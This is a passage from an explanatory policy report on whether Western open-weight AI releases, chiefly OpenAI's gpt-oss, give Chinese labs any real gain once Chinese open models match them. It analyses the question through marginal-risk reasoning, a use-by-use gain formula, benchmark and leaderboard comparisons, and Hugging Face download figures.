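# Does a Western open-weight release still speed up China's AI labs once Chinese open models lead?

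## What is the argument, and when did it arise?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, usually without the data or code used to train it. A closed model's weights stay private, and people can use it only through its developer's service. When an American company publishes weights, Chinese labs can download them as easily as American ones, which causes some of the unease about open release in US security circles. In 2025 a counterargument became prominent, that a lab which already has a better model has little to gain from a worse one. By then, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (with Kimi) were publishing open-weight models that many observers rated at least as good as the Western ones. The occasion for this argument was OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight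 models, on 5 August 2025.

### What a release gives away

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials: during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well, and the final settings hold much of what the training achieved. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job.

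A developer cannot take back published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper that argues for releasing models in tiers, stresses that others can fine-tune away an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody can contain the model after release. Publishing the weights also discloses the model's design, because people need to know how its layers fit together to run it.

Companies that release a model's weights usually withhold what others would need to train it again. Albergotti (2025) explains in *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta* that companies say "open weights" rather than "open source" because they do not publish the training data. Meta's Llama 2 is typical. EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own open models, notes that Meta's technical report described the training data in a few general sentences, and that Meta supplied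 code for loading the model but not for training it from scratch. A team that wanted to build a competitor still had to collect its own data, write its own training software and find engineers who could run a large computing cluster.

OpenAI withheld much the same things when it released gpt-oss. In the model card, it describes the training data as trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, but it published neither the data nor the training code. It also withheld the base models, which are the versions produced by the first and longest stage of training, before the developer tunes them into assistants. Researchers often find base models easier to adapt. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI also kept the methods behind its strongest closed models private. She cites Dylan Patel, founder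 of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known architectural components so that it could release a useful model without revealing what made its best ones work.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote on launch day in Interconnects' *gpt-oss* that OpenAI had revealed more of its technical stack than in any earlier release. Outsiders could for the first time see the raw chain of thought of an OpenAI reasoning model, the working text it produces before it answers, and study how the model calls tools in the middle of that text. This is compatible with Patel's point, because the architecture was common knowledge but the behaviour from OpenAI's later training stages was new to outsiders.

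### The argument in three sentences

The US government had already framed the debate over open weights around how much risk they add. A July 2024 report from the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defined this marginal risk as the risk that widely available weights pose beyond that of other existing technologies, including closed models. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds no marginal risk if every library has a book on it.

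Marginal acceleration applies the same subtraction to a rival's progress. It is T₀ − T₁, where T₀ is when a Chinese lab would reach some level of performance without a particular release, and T₁ is when it reaches that level with the release. If the lab gets there in March instead of May, the release sped it up by two months. One can also measure how much further along the lab is on a fixed date because of the release. Either way, the comparison removes only that release and leaves the rival with any other good models it would have had.

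Nobody observes T₀, so people who argue about a release compare it with a baseline they can observe, which is the models and methods that the rival's labs already have when the release comes out. This baseline changes over time, so a model that would have helped a lab greatly in one year may be worth nothing to it two years later.

The argument has no settled name, so this report uses "parity argument". A release speeds up a rival only if it provides something the rival's labs don't already have. Once the rival's own open models match or exceed the released one, its labs already have most of what the release contains, so they gain little or nothing from it.

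### The Llama years

Nobody could have made the argument in this form for most of 2023 and 2024, because the leading open models were Western. Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023, when Microsoft and Google were bringing out chatbots built on closed models (Fortune, 2023), and released Llama 2 later that year. Chinese developers were in a poor position at the time. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) dates the shock they faced to the autumn of 2022, when Washington restricted exports of advanced chips in October and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November.

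In February 2024, the New York Times reported that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on underlying systems from the United States, mainly LLaMA (Mozur, Liu and Metz, *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*). More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the newspaper that China trailed by at least a year in generative AI. Jenny Xiao, an investor at Leonis Capital, put the frontier gap (the time by which China's best models trailed the best closed American ones) at two to three years. She said that the models Chinese companies built from scratch "aren't very good", so many firms used fine-tuned Western models instead.

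The report's lead example was 01.AI, a start-up whose model Yi-34B had topped a leaderboard of open models in November 2023, when the company was eight months old. The reporters wrote that some of its technology came from LLaMA. EleutherAI published a correction explaining that 01.AI had adopted the architecture of Llama 2 but had trained its own weights on its own English and Chinese data. The dispute had begun with a request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the company rename two components so that other people's software would work with them. Meta had not invented the architecture either, since one element came from Google in 2020 and another from researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology in 2021. EleutherAI concluded that publishing the Llama 2 weights did not let other teams build a competitor for free any more than they already could.

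This is close to the parity argument, but EleutherAI claimed that the *methods* in Llama 2 were already public, not that China had a model as good. The baseline therefore included those methods, whatever models Chinese labs had. EleutherAI acknowledged that Llama 2 had helped make one efficiency technique standard and had become the format that third-party software was built for. Both help a newcomer, though much less than a finished set of weights does. The correction also does not contradict Xiao's observation, because firms that fine-tuned Western models were using the weights themselves, not just methods that were already known.

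The best-documented case of that kind came from the military. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama for military use and described the work in a paper that June (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*). They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a version with 13 billion parameters, on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. The paper reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but it did not define performance, and Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do or whether anyone had put it into service. A second paper, by two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC, described using Llama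 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had little means of enforcing it, so it argued that the episode did not matter. In a statement that the Taipei Times (2024) printed with the Reuters story, a spokesperson said "the alleged role of a single, and outdated, version" of an American open model was irrelevant because China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, added that ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogue records were a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models.

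Meta's reply is an early and weak form of the parity argument. Meta did not name a Chinese model that could have done the same job. It cited the size of China's spending, which does not measure how much effort this release saved these researchers. Their choice of Llama 2 is weak evidence that they had no handier substitute when they started. Pineau's point is better because it concerns what the adaptation achieved, and a light fine-tune of a small model probably achieved little. The case also concerns the users of a model more than the builders of one. An intelligence analyst with a better search tool is a security problem for the United States, but the tool does not bring a Chinese lab closer to its next model. Discussions of open weights often do not separate helping users from helping builders. ChatBIT was still the lead example in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a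 July 2025 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute of international studies.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close enough to the American products to unsettle investors. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed. More Chinese releases followed through the spring and summer, including Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 and new models from Alibaba and Z.ai in July. On 30 July the programmer and blogger Simon Willison listed the month's releases and called it undeniable that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese labs (Willison 2025). That judgement needs to be checked on each measure separately.

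OpenAI released gpt-oss six days later. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion and runs on a good laptop. Both handle only text. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone, including in China, use the models commercially or to train other models.

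OpenAI's own case for the release was about influence. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) describes AI models as a form of soft power and argues that the country whose models spread most widely will shape the standards others follow. It does not discuss what Chinese labs might take from the weights.

Lambert was writing about the dangers of open models in general, such as misuse, and not about whether gpt-oss would speed up Chinese developers. He wrote that the marginal risks of open models had proved less extreme than many people had thought, "at least for text only", and that once Meta and the Chinese labs had shown OpenAI this, the way was clear for a release. His point is easily mistaken for the parity argument because both compare a release with a baseline that other people's releases have raised. On the competition with China, he worried that American open models had been falling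 further behind all year, and he welcomed gpt-oss as the first sign that this might stop.

Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the blog Interconnected, saw influence running from China to the United States. He thought R1 had paved the way for gpt-oss, including its permissive licence and visible chain of thought. He approved, because each side's open work would now help the other's. Help for Chinese labs was exactly what the critics feared, and Xu's view is hard to reconcile with any claim that those labs had nothing to gain. The critics expected Chinese labs to benefit most from gpt-oss, chiefly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Sceptics answered that Alibaba already had an open model level with gpt-oss on the benchmarks where gpt-oss did well, and had no reason to train on the outputs of a less reliable model. Both sides were arguing directly about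 China's gain, and the sceptics were applying the parity argument to a single release.

A few weeks earlier, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had described the incentives at a conference in Singapore. According to Gordon's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, she said that a company at the front has a valuable asset and will not hand it to competitors for free, whereas a company that cannot compete there gains a reputation by giving its model away. Gordon concluded that OpenAI's release put American AI in the unusual position of following. That was a fair description of open models but not of closed ones, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the same week with its weights private.

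### Nothing, or only a little

"Little or nothing" covers two different claims. In the strict form of the parity argument, the rival gains nothing, meaning T₀ − T₁ is zero for every capability and every lab. A single counterexample would disprove this, such as a Chinese team copying a training technique from gpt-oss that would otherwise have taken it a month to work out.

The lenient form of the argument holds that the rival gains little, rather than nothing as the strict form claims, so it can still be true if one team saved a month. Testing it requires estimating the time saved and comparing that with something, such as the frontier gap. A month is small compared with a gap of two years but substantial compared with one of four months, and twelve releases that each save a month may add up to a substantial gain in either case.

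Few people who use the argument say whether they mean that the gain is small or that it is zero. Meta's word "irrelevant" could mean either. Lambert, writing about risk, moved from one kind of claim to the other in consecutive sentences, saying first that the risks were less extreme than people had thought and then that Meta and China had shown that "there was no risk here". Benchmark scores can show that a Chinese model performs about as well as gpt-oss, which supports the view that the gain is small but does not establish that it is zero, because two models with the same score may have come from different methods and may fail at different tasks.

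## What has to be true for the rival to gain nothing?

Written out in full, the strict form of the parity argument runs:

1. A lab can gain from a release in two ways: by using the weights for something, or by learning from the release how to build better models.
2. For every use the lab has for the released model, it already has a substitute that works at least as well and costs no more to run.
3. The release discloses no useful method that the lab does not already know.
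4. Therefore the lab gains nothing from the release.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The claim about substitutes is hard to establish because it covers every use of the released model, and a defender has to check them all. Besides answering customers' questions with the model, a lab might fine-tune it into a product, have it write code for its engineers, or train its own model on the outputs.

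US officials described both kinds of gain before the argument became popular. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its July 2024 report, warned that developers in "countries of concern" could use American open models instead of paying to train their own, and spend the savings on better products or marketing. They could also learn about architecture and training techniques from the models. NTIA believed that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. The warning about savings depends on that belief, since a company that can download an equally good Chinese model avoids the cost of training anyway, but the warning about techniques still applies because a weaker model can contain an unfamiliar technique. NTIA did not estimate either gain, and said it was unknown how much American open models supported rival countries' AI development.

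### Adding up the gain, use by use

Let rᵢ be how well the released model performs on use i, and sᵢ how well the lab's best substitute performs on it. Let wᵢ be the weight of that use, meaning how much it matters to the lab, and let M be the value of any methods the release discloses that the lab did not know. The lab's gain is then

G = Σ wᵢ × max(0, rᵢ − sᵢ) + M

where Σ means adding up the results for all the uses. The term max(0, rᵢ − sᵢ) is the released model's lead over the substitute if it has one, and zero otherwise. It is never negative, because the lab keeps its own models and can go on using them wherever they are better.

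In an invented example, a lab has four uses for a model and cares about them equally, so each use has a weight of a quarter.

| Use | Release | Best substitute | Difference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | 70 | 80 | −10 | 0 |
| Producing worked solutions to train on | 90 | 85 | +5 | 5 |
| Sorting training data | 60 | 75 | −15 | 0 |
| Calling software tools | 95 | 80 | +15 | 15 |
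| Average | 78.75 | 80 | −1.25 | 5 |

A leaderboard that ranked models by their average score would put the release slightly behind, but the lab still gains 5 points on worked solutions and 15 on tools. With equal weights, G = (5 + 15) / 4 = 5 points, plus M. Parity on average does not imply parity on each use, because the average offsets the release's strengths with its weaknesses in coding and data sorting, which do the lab no harm.

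The size of the gain also depends on what the lab is trying to do. If tool use had a weight of 0.7 and the other three uses 0.1 each, the gain would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.7 × 15 = 11 points. A lab that only wanted help with coding and data sorting would gain only M from the same release.

Averages can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose China had two specialised models instead, one scoring 80, 95, 50 and 60 on the four uses and the other 60, 50, 75 and 96. Their averages are 71.25 and 70.25, so the release would beat both comfortably on a leaderboard. But a lab that could run both would pick the better one for each use, getting 80, 95, 75 and 96. The release doesn't exceed any of those scores, so the sum is zero. The parity argument can therefore hold even when no single Chinese model matches the release overall.

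These scores have to reflect cost as well as quality. A model that does a task slightly worse at a tenth of the price may be more useful, especially to a lab that is short of chips. Small differences in quality may also not matter. If 80 points are enough for a lab's data-sorting pipeline, a model that scores 90 doesn't improve it much.

G is measured in points, but marginal acceleration, T₀ − T₁, is measured in months. Converting points to months requires knowing how much faster a lab works when its coding assistant improves by, say, 5 points, and how much of the lab's schedule depends on coding. A lab limited mainly by computing power might barely speed up. So a positive G disproves the strict form of the argument but not the lenient one.

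M is separate from the sum because it does not depend on how well the released model performs. If the release were worse than the substitutes on all four uses, the sum would be zero and G would equal M. EleutherAI's defence of Llama 2 amounted to a claim that M was small, while the sceptics who pointed to Alibaba's model in 2025 were making a claim about the sum. Evidence for one claim does not support the other, and the strict form of the parity argument holds only if both are true.

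### When the substitute comes later

The formula compares a release with what the lab has on release day. But a lab without a substitute on that day may get one a few months later, in which case the release only speeds it up by those months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a simple way to account for this.

Commey studies dual-use models, which can help both attackers and defenders, for instance by finding flaws in software. If the developer withholds such a model, a well-resourced adversary might develop a substitute, steal one, distil one from a model it can reach, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign release. Commey assumes that an adequate substitute arrives at random, at a constant rate of λ per year, the sum of the rates for all these routes. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the probability that the adversary has a substitute by date t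 is 1 − exp(−λt).

If the developer publishes the weights instead, the adversary has the capability from the start, so that probability becomes 1. Let q be how useful the capability is to the adversary. The release adds q multiplied by the probability that the adversary would otherwise still be waiting:

q × [1 − (1 − exp(−λt))] = q·exp(−λt)

Here is what the formula gives after one year for three values of λ.

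| λ (per year) | Average wait | Probability of having a substitute after one year | What the release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 18% | 0.82q |
| 0.95 | about 1 year | 61% | 0.39q |
| 4 | 3 months | 98% | 0.02q |

The middle value is Commey's baseline for a sophisticated adversary. The others come from extreme cases in the paper, and Commey used 4 only to work out whether defenders could get a useful head start on an adversary.

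If an adversary already has an adequate substitute, its probability of having the capability is 1 at every date, with or without the release, so the release adds q × (1 − 1) = 0. This is the parity argument applied to one actor and one capability.

Commey then works out what this means for society as a whole, by comparing an open release that includes default safeguards with access through a controlled service. The difference in welfare is

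(Δb + Δh − Δm) / ρ − ΔI

where Δh is the harm that defenders prevent because they have the model, Δb is the change in other benefits, and Δm is the added misuse by opportunists. These are yearly amounts, and dividing them by the discount rate ρ turns them into a present value. ΔI is the one-time cost of a release that nobody can reverse. The formula has no term for the adversary's capability, because that capability is the same under both policies and drops out of the subtraction. The result doesn't always favour release. Opportunists often have no substitute, so for them λ is close to zero and the release adds nearly the whole of q.

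This model of attack and defence measures harm and protection, but doesn't represent how fast a lab improves its next model. It also treats access as all or nothing, so a substitute is either adequate or absent. Commey acknowledges that partial substitutes would need a more complicated model. This matters because a lab may have a good substitute for coding and a poor one for tool use, as in the four-use example.

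The reasoning about waiting also applies to research, where the effect of a release depends on who receives it, which capability they lack and how soon they would have got it anyway. But a year-end figure can understate the effect on a lab. With λ = 4, the release adds only 0.02q after one year, yet it gave the lab the capability three months early on average. The lab could have used those months to run experiments, and it keeps the results after the substitute arrives, whereas an attacker who would have had the tool by the date of the attack anyway may have gained nothing from getting it early.

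Nobody has measured λ for Chinese labs or anyone else. Commey calls the parameter values illustrative and lists the time that sophisticated actors need to find an adequate substitute among six quantities that remain unmeasured. Commey also warns against treating the lag between open and closed models as a measure of λ, because the lag compares release dates, whereas λ describes when a particular actor can start using an adequate substitute. Commey cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, published in July 2026, that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the lag did measure λ, a lag of five months would suggest a value of about 2.4.

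### Why a misuse test does not settle the question

Commey presents the model as formalizing one part of marginal risk, a concept NTIA also used in 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of the concept. Its 25 authors include Joelle Pineau, the Meta vice president who later played down the significance of ChatBIT. The paper defines marginal risk more narrowly than NTIA does, counting only the added risk from intentional misuse.

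They set out six steps for assessing it, which can be illustrated with spear-phishing, or fraudulent email written for a particular victim. First, the analyst identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The second step is to establish how much spear-phishing people already face without open models, and the third is to establish what already protects them, such as spam filters. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the danger. They may add little here, since filters can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. Fifth, the analyst considers how easily defences could adapt to any new risk, perhaps with the help of open models. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will become cheaper to run.

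Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be right, but they were not enough on their own to establish that open models had increased the risk. In their own preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and developers could not enforce any safeguards.

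The approach spread quickly. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus on judging the risks of openness this way. The Chinese lab Z.ai has also adopted it, in a joint document with the safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It recommends the most intensive checks for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter ones for releases well below them.

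This resembles the parity argument closely enough that people can confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other. OpenAI's safety study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is easy to misread this way because it used DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models as its open-weight baselines. It examined how much gpt-oss added to malicious capabilities, not whether those Chinese developers could build a better model with help from gpt-oss.

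The six steps would fit that second question poorly. Misuse analysts look for someone who intends harm, but a lab that studies a released model may be doing only what the licence permits. Two of the six steps also cover defences, and defences such as spam filters don't stop a competitor's engineers from learning from the model. The relevant capabilities differ too. An image model that makes it easier to produce sexual pictures of real people can carry a considerable marginal risk without helping anyone train a language model. A model whose documentation explains a better training method could add no misuse risk and still save a rival lab months of work.

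The two questions also need different baselines. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, some companies measure a new model's marginal risk against a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and others against the riskiest models already available. Compared with 2023 technology, almost any recent open-weight model would seem to help China a great deal. The parity argument requires comparing the release with what Chinese labs already have, including their private models and the experience of their staff.

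They also have to count models that are on their way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found it unclear whether a risk assessment should take competitors' expected models into account, and warned that doing so could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. That worry is sensible for risk assessment, but for marginal acceleration, a Chinese model due next month counts because it can bring T₀ closer.

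Even if the rival gains nothing, a release is not necessarily wise, because the objections about misuse remain. NTIA made a similar point about marginal risk when it wrote that the existence of unsafe models does not justify distributing another equally unsafe one.

### Why it matters that China's best models are open

So far "the rival" has meant a single lab, but a country has many labs with different models. Suppose one of ten labs has a closed model that scores 85 on some use, while the other nine rely on models that score 60. A Western release that scores 80 doesn't help the leading lab, but it gives each of the other nine a 20-point gain. If the leader then publishes its weights, and all ten labs can run the model, the same Western release helps none of them. The country's best score is 85 in both cases, so comparing only each country's best model would not reveal the difference.

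The other nine might be able to pay for access to the leader's closed model, but this is a poorer substitute. They could collect its outputs but not freely modify its weights, and the leader could cut them off. An open release removes that dependence. Commey cites DeepSeek-R1 as a release that helped several kinds of actor find an adequate substitute sooner, whatever American labs withheld. DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside it, which brought some of the benefit to people with less hardware.

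However, a lab may be unable to run a model that it can download. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026, and recommends running it on at least 64 AI accelerators working together. A well-funded company can probably manage that, but a university group or a young start-up may not be able to. For them, a smaller Western model could still be an improvement, even though a much stronger Chinese one is free to download. The score sᵢ in the formula therefore has to come from the best substitute that the particular lab can run, which may be much smaller than the top model on the leaderboard.

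It also matters that the substitutes are Chinese, because Chinese labs would still have them if Western companies stopped publishing weights altogether. An older Western model is also part of the baseline, so in principle it could be just as good a substitute for a single release. If China's best substitute for gpt-oss were a Llama model, OpenAI could truthfully say that its own release added little. But Meta could have said the same about Llama if OpenAI had released first, and the two releases together might have helped China a great deal. A government therefore could not use either company's argument to predict what would happen if it restricted all Western releases.

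Open models also make the premise about substitutes easier to check, because outsiders can download them and test them on particular uses. The results are only a minimum for what the model's developer could use, because it may have a better model it has not published. Its competitors have no access to that private model, so the published weights are a better guide to what they could use without the Western release.

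## Did Chinese open models really lead, and on which measures?

When gpt-oss came out in August 2025, at least one Chinese open model beat it on most of the widely quoted general rankings. But gpt-oss was much smaller than those models, and no model that ran on the same hardware did better on standard tests. Whether China led therefore depends partly on whether a lab wants the best open model or the best one it can run cheaply. Closed American models were further ahead, by an average of seven months according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, but Chinese labs cannot download them.

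### Test scores in August 2025

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs the same set of tests on each model and combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index. The day after the release, Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) gave these figures:

| Model | Developer | Index score | Total parameters | Parameters active per token |
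|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | Alibaba | 64 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 59 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 58 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 48 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |

All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much computing it does for each token.

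R1's one-point lead is too small to mean much, so on this index the case for a Chinese lead depended on Qwen. But one model is enough for the parity argument, because every Chinese lab could download Qwen.

The gap was wider in coding. On Aider's Polyglot test, a set of programming exercises in several languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 41.8 per cent, compared with 59.1 for Kimi K2 and 56.9 for DeepSeek-R1. VentureBeat reported these scores the day after the release. They may understate what gpt-oss could do, because hosting companies were still working out how to run it. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, warned that unstable infrastructure could explain some of the early problems.

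On at least one test of tool use, gpt-oss-120b beat DeepSeek R1. It scored 67.8 per cent to R1's 63.9 on the retail part of Tau-Bench, where a model has to handle customers' requests by operating software. A lab that relied on R1 might therefore have gained something from gpt-oss for this kind of task, but a lead of about four points is modest, and R1 was not the only Chinese model the lab could have used.

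Early users disagreed about how broad gpt-oss's abilities were. Kyle Corbitt, an independent developer, called it "extremely spiky", meaning very good at the tasks OpenAI had trained it on and bad at everything else. A researcher at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models, thought it knew less about the world than a good model with 32 billion parameters. Others complained that it put equations into poems. But Artificial Analysis found no area of particular weakness in its own tests. The complaints and the test results could both be right, because tests made up largely of reasoning and technical problems don't measure how well a model writes poetry.

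Bad poetry matters little to a lab that wants to improve its next model. Weak general knowledge matters more if the lab plans to train on gpt-oss's outputs, because its next model could end up with the same gaps. Neither complaint shows that a Chinese model was better at mathematics and coding, where gpt-oss was strong. Qwen's index score is better evidence of that.

### The strongest model for its size

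OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in a 60.8-gigabyte compressed format, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte processor such as Nvidia's H100. Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, and gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent that could run on a consumer graphics card.

The Chinese models needed much more hardware. DeepSeek published R1 at eight bits per parameter, for a total of about 671 gigabytes. Holding that would take at least nine H100s, before allowing for working memory. Users can compress a model further, usually with some loss of quality, but even at four bits per parameter Qwen3-235B would take up about 118 gigabytes and need two H100s.

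A large lab has plenty of processors, so a model that fits on one H100 is mostly a convenience. The computation needed per token could matter more. Qwen3-235B activates about four times as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-120b, so it needs considerably more computation for jobs involving billions of tokens, such as sorting training data or writing practice problems. A lab short of chips could reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that needed several times less computation.

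Chinese developers also had smaller models, but these scored lower on the index. Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, the closest in size to gpt-oss-120b, has 106 billion parameters and came out about a week before gpt-oss. In figures that Meinhardt and colleagues collected in December 2025, it scored 47 and gpt-oss-120b scored 59. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with 3 billion active parameters, scored 44.

The premise about substitutes did not hold in August 2025, because Qwen3-235B was good enough but probably cost more to run than gpt-oss-120b. Chinese labs therefore had something to gain, but this doesn't show that they gained much. A lab could make up the difference by paying for more computing, and the advantage soon shrank. By December, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, scored 57, two points behind gpt-oss-120b.

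### What the Stanford brief counted

The most widely cited evidence for a Chinese lead is a brief by Meinhardt and colleagues, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and DigiChina project published in December 2025. The researchers hand-picked four model families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) to illustrate the range of Chinese work and examined them in detail. For the wider comparison, they used existing sources, including Hugging Face download data and a Chatbot Arena ranking.

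Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the highest-placed American open model. Eight of the 22 came from Alibaba and seven from DeepSeek. Many were versions of the same model, so there were fewer than 22 separate efforts to catch up with OpenAI.

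Some of the margins were also tiny. The ranking uses Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess in which a model that leads by d points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The top Chinese model, GLM-4.6, scored 1442 to gpt-oss-120b's 1368. A 74-point lead means voters should prefer GLM-4.6 about 60 per cent of the time. The original Qwen3-235B led gpt-oss-120b by only one point, so voters should prefer it about half the time. The site gives models with such small differences a shared rank, and nine of the 22 Chinese releases shared gpt-oss-120b's.

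The same table in the brief includes three other scores, and the size of the Chinese lead varies enormously between them:

| Measure | gpt-oss-120b | Chinese releases scoring higher, of the 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, overall | 1368 | 22 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 1398 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning | 80.8 | 20 (one has no score) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 59 | 3 (one has no score) |

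The three models that beat gpt-oss-120b on the index were Kimi K2 Thinking and two versions of Qwen3-235B. The figure of 22, which people quote as a measure of ability, reflects voters' preferences, and voters may favour a friendly tone or a well-organised answer. The index measures how well models solve hard problems, which is closer to what an AI lab would want from a borrowed model. China's lead on the index was narrow and depended on two model families.

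Only ten of the 22 releases were out when gpt-oss appeared on 5 August, going by their release dates and version names. The other twelve could not have been substitutes for it that day, but they show how quickly Chinese labs would have had alternatives anyway. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) gave it a score of 67, clearly above every other open model at the time.

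Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, did much better in the ranking than gpt-oss. It scored 1429, and only three Chinese releases scored higher. Voters can be expected to prefer GLM-4.6 to it about 52 per cent of the time. The Western position in the votes therefore looks much stronger when Mistral is included than when only American models are counted. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, Mistral Large 3 scored only 40.

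### Downloads measure adoption

Meinhardt and colleagues also reported that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8 per cent for American developers. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63 per cent of new derivative models on the site (those made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting another model) were based on Chinese models.

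These figures show that developers around the world were choosing Chinese models, but people choose models for many reasons besides ability. A model may be small enough for a laptop, have a convenient licence or work with software the developer already uses. Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, could attract millions of downloads without being any use to DeepSeek, which already has far better models. Meinhardt and colleagues say users liked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even though they weren't the best at everything.

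Download counts also measure use poorly. A company whose software fetches a fresh copy for every new server may add thousands of downloads, while a lab that copies the weights once and runs them for a year adds one. Adoption can also lag behind quality, because developers don't rebuild a working product every time a better model comes out. Llama kept its lead in downloads until September 2025, months after Chinese models had outscored it on tests.

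The count of derivative models is a little more informative, since adapting a model takes effort and people presumably try to start from a good one. Derivatives of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models had been outpacing those of the major American and European models since January 2025. These derivatives may also help Chinese labs directly, because a start-up that builds on Qwen can use other people's adaptations and tools. But a small model can have many adaptations without any of them matching a strong model, so the 63 per cent figure cannot show that China had a substitute for gpt-oss.

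Adoption of Chinese models continued to grow in 2026. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, put the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 41 per cent over the previous year. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese labs generated 73 per cent of tokens in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, and American labs 19 per cent. But the OpenRouter figures cover only one platform. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which relays them from CNBC, also cites a Lowy Institute analysis in which American models had 81 per cent of the app download market in the third quarter. Developers shopping for cheap tokens favour Chinese models, while people installing chatbots on their phones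 mostly choose American ones, and neither preference is a test of which model is the most capable.

### The lead in 2026

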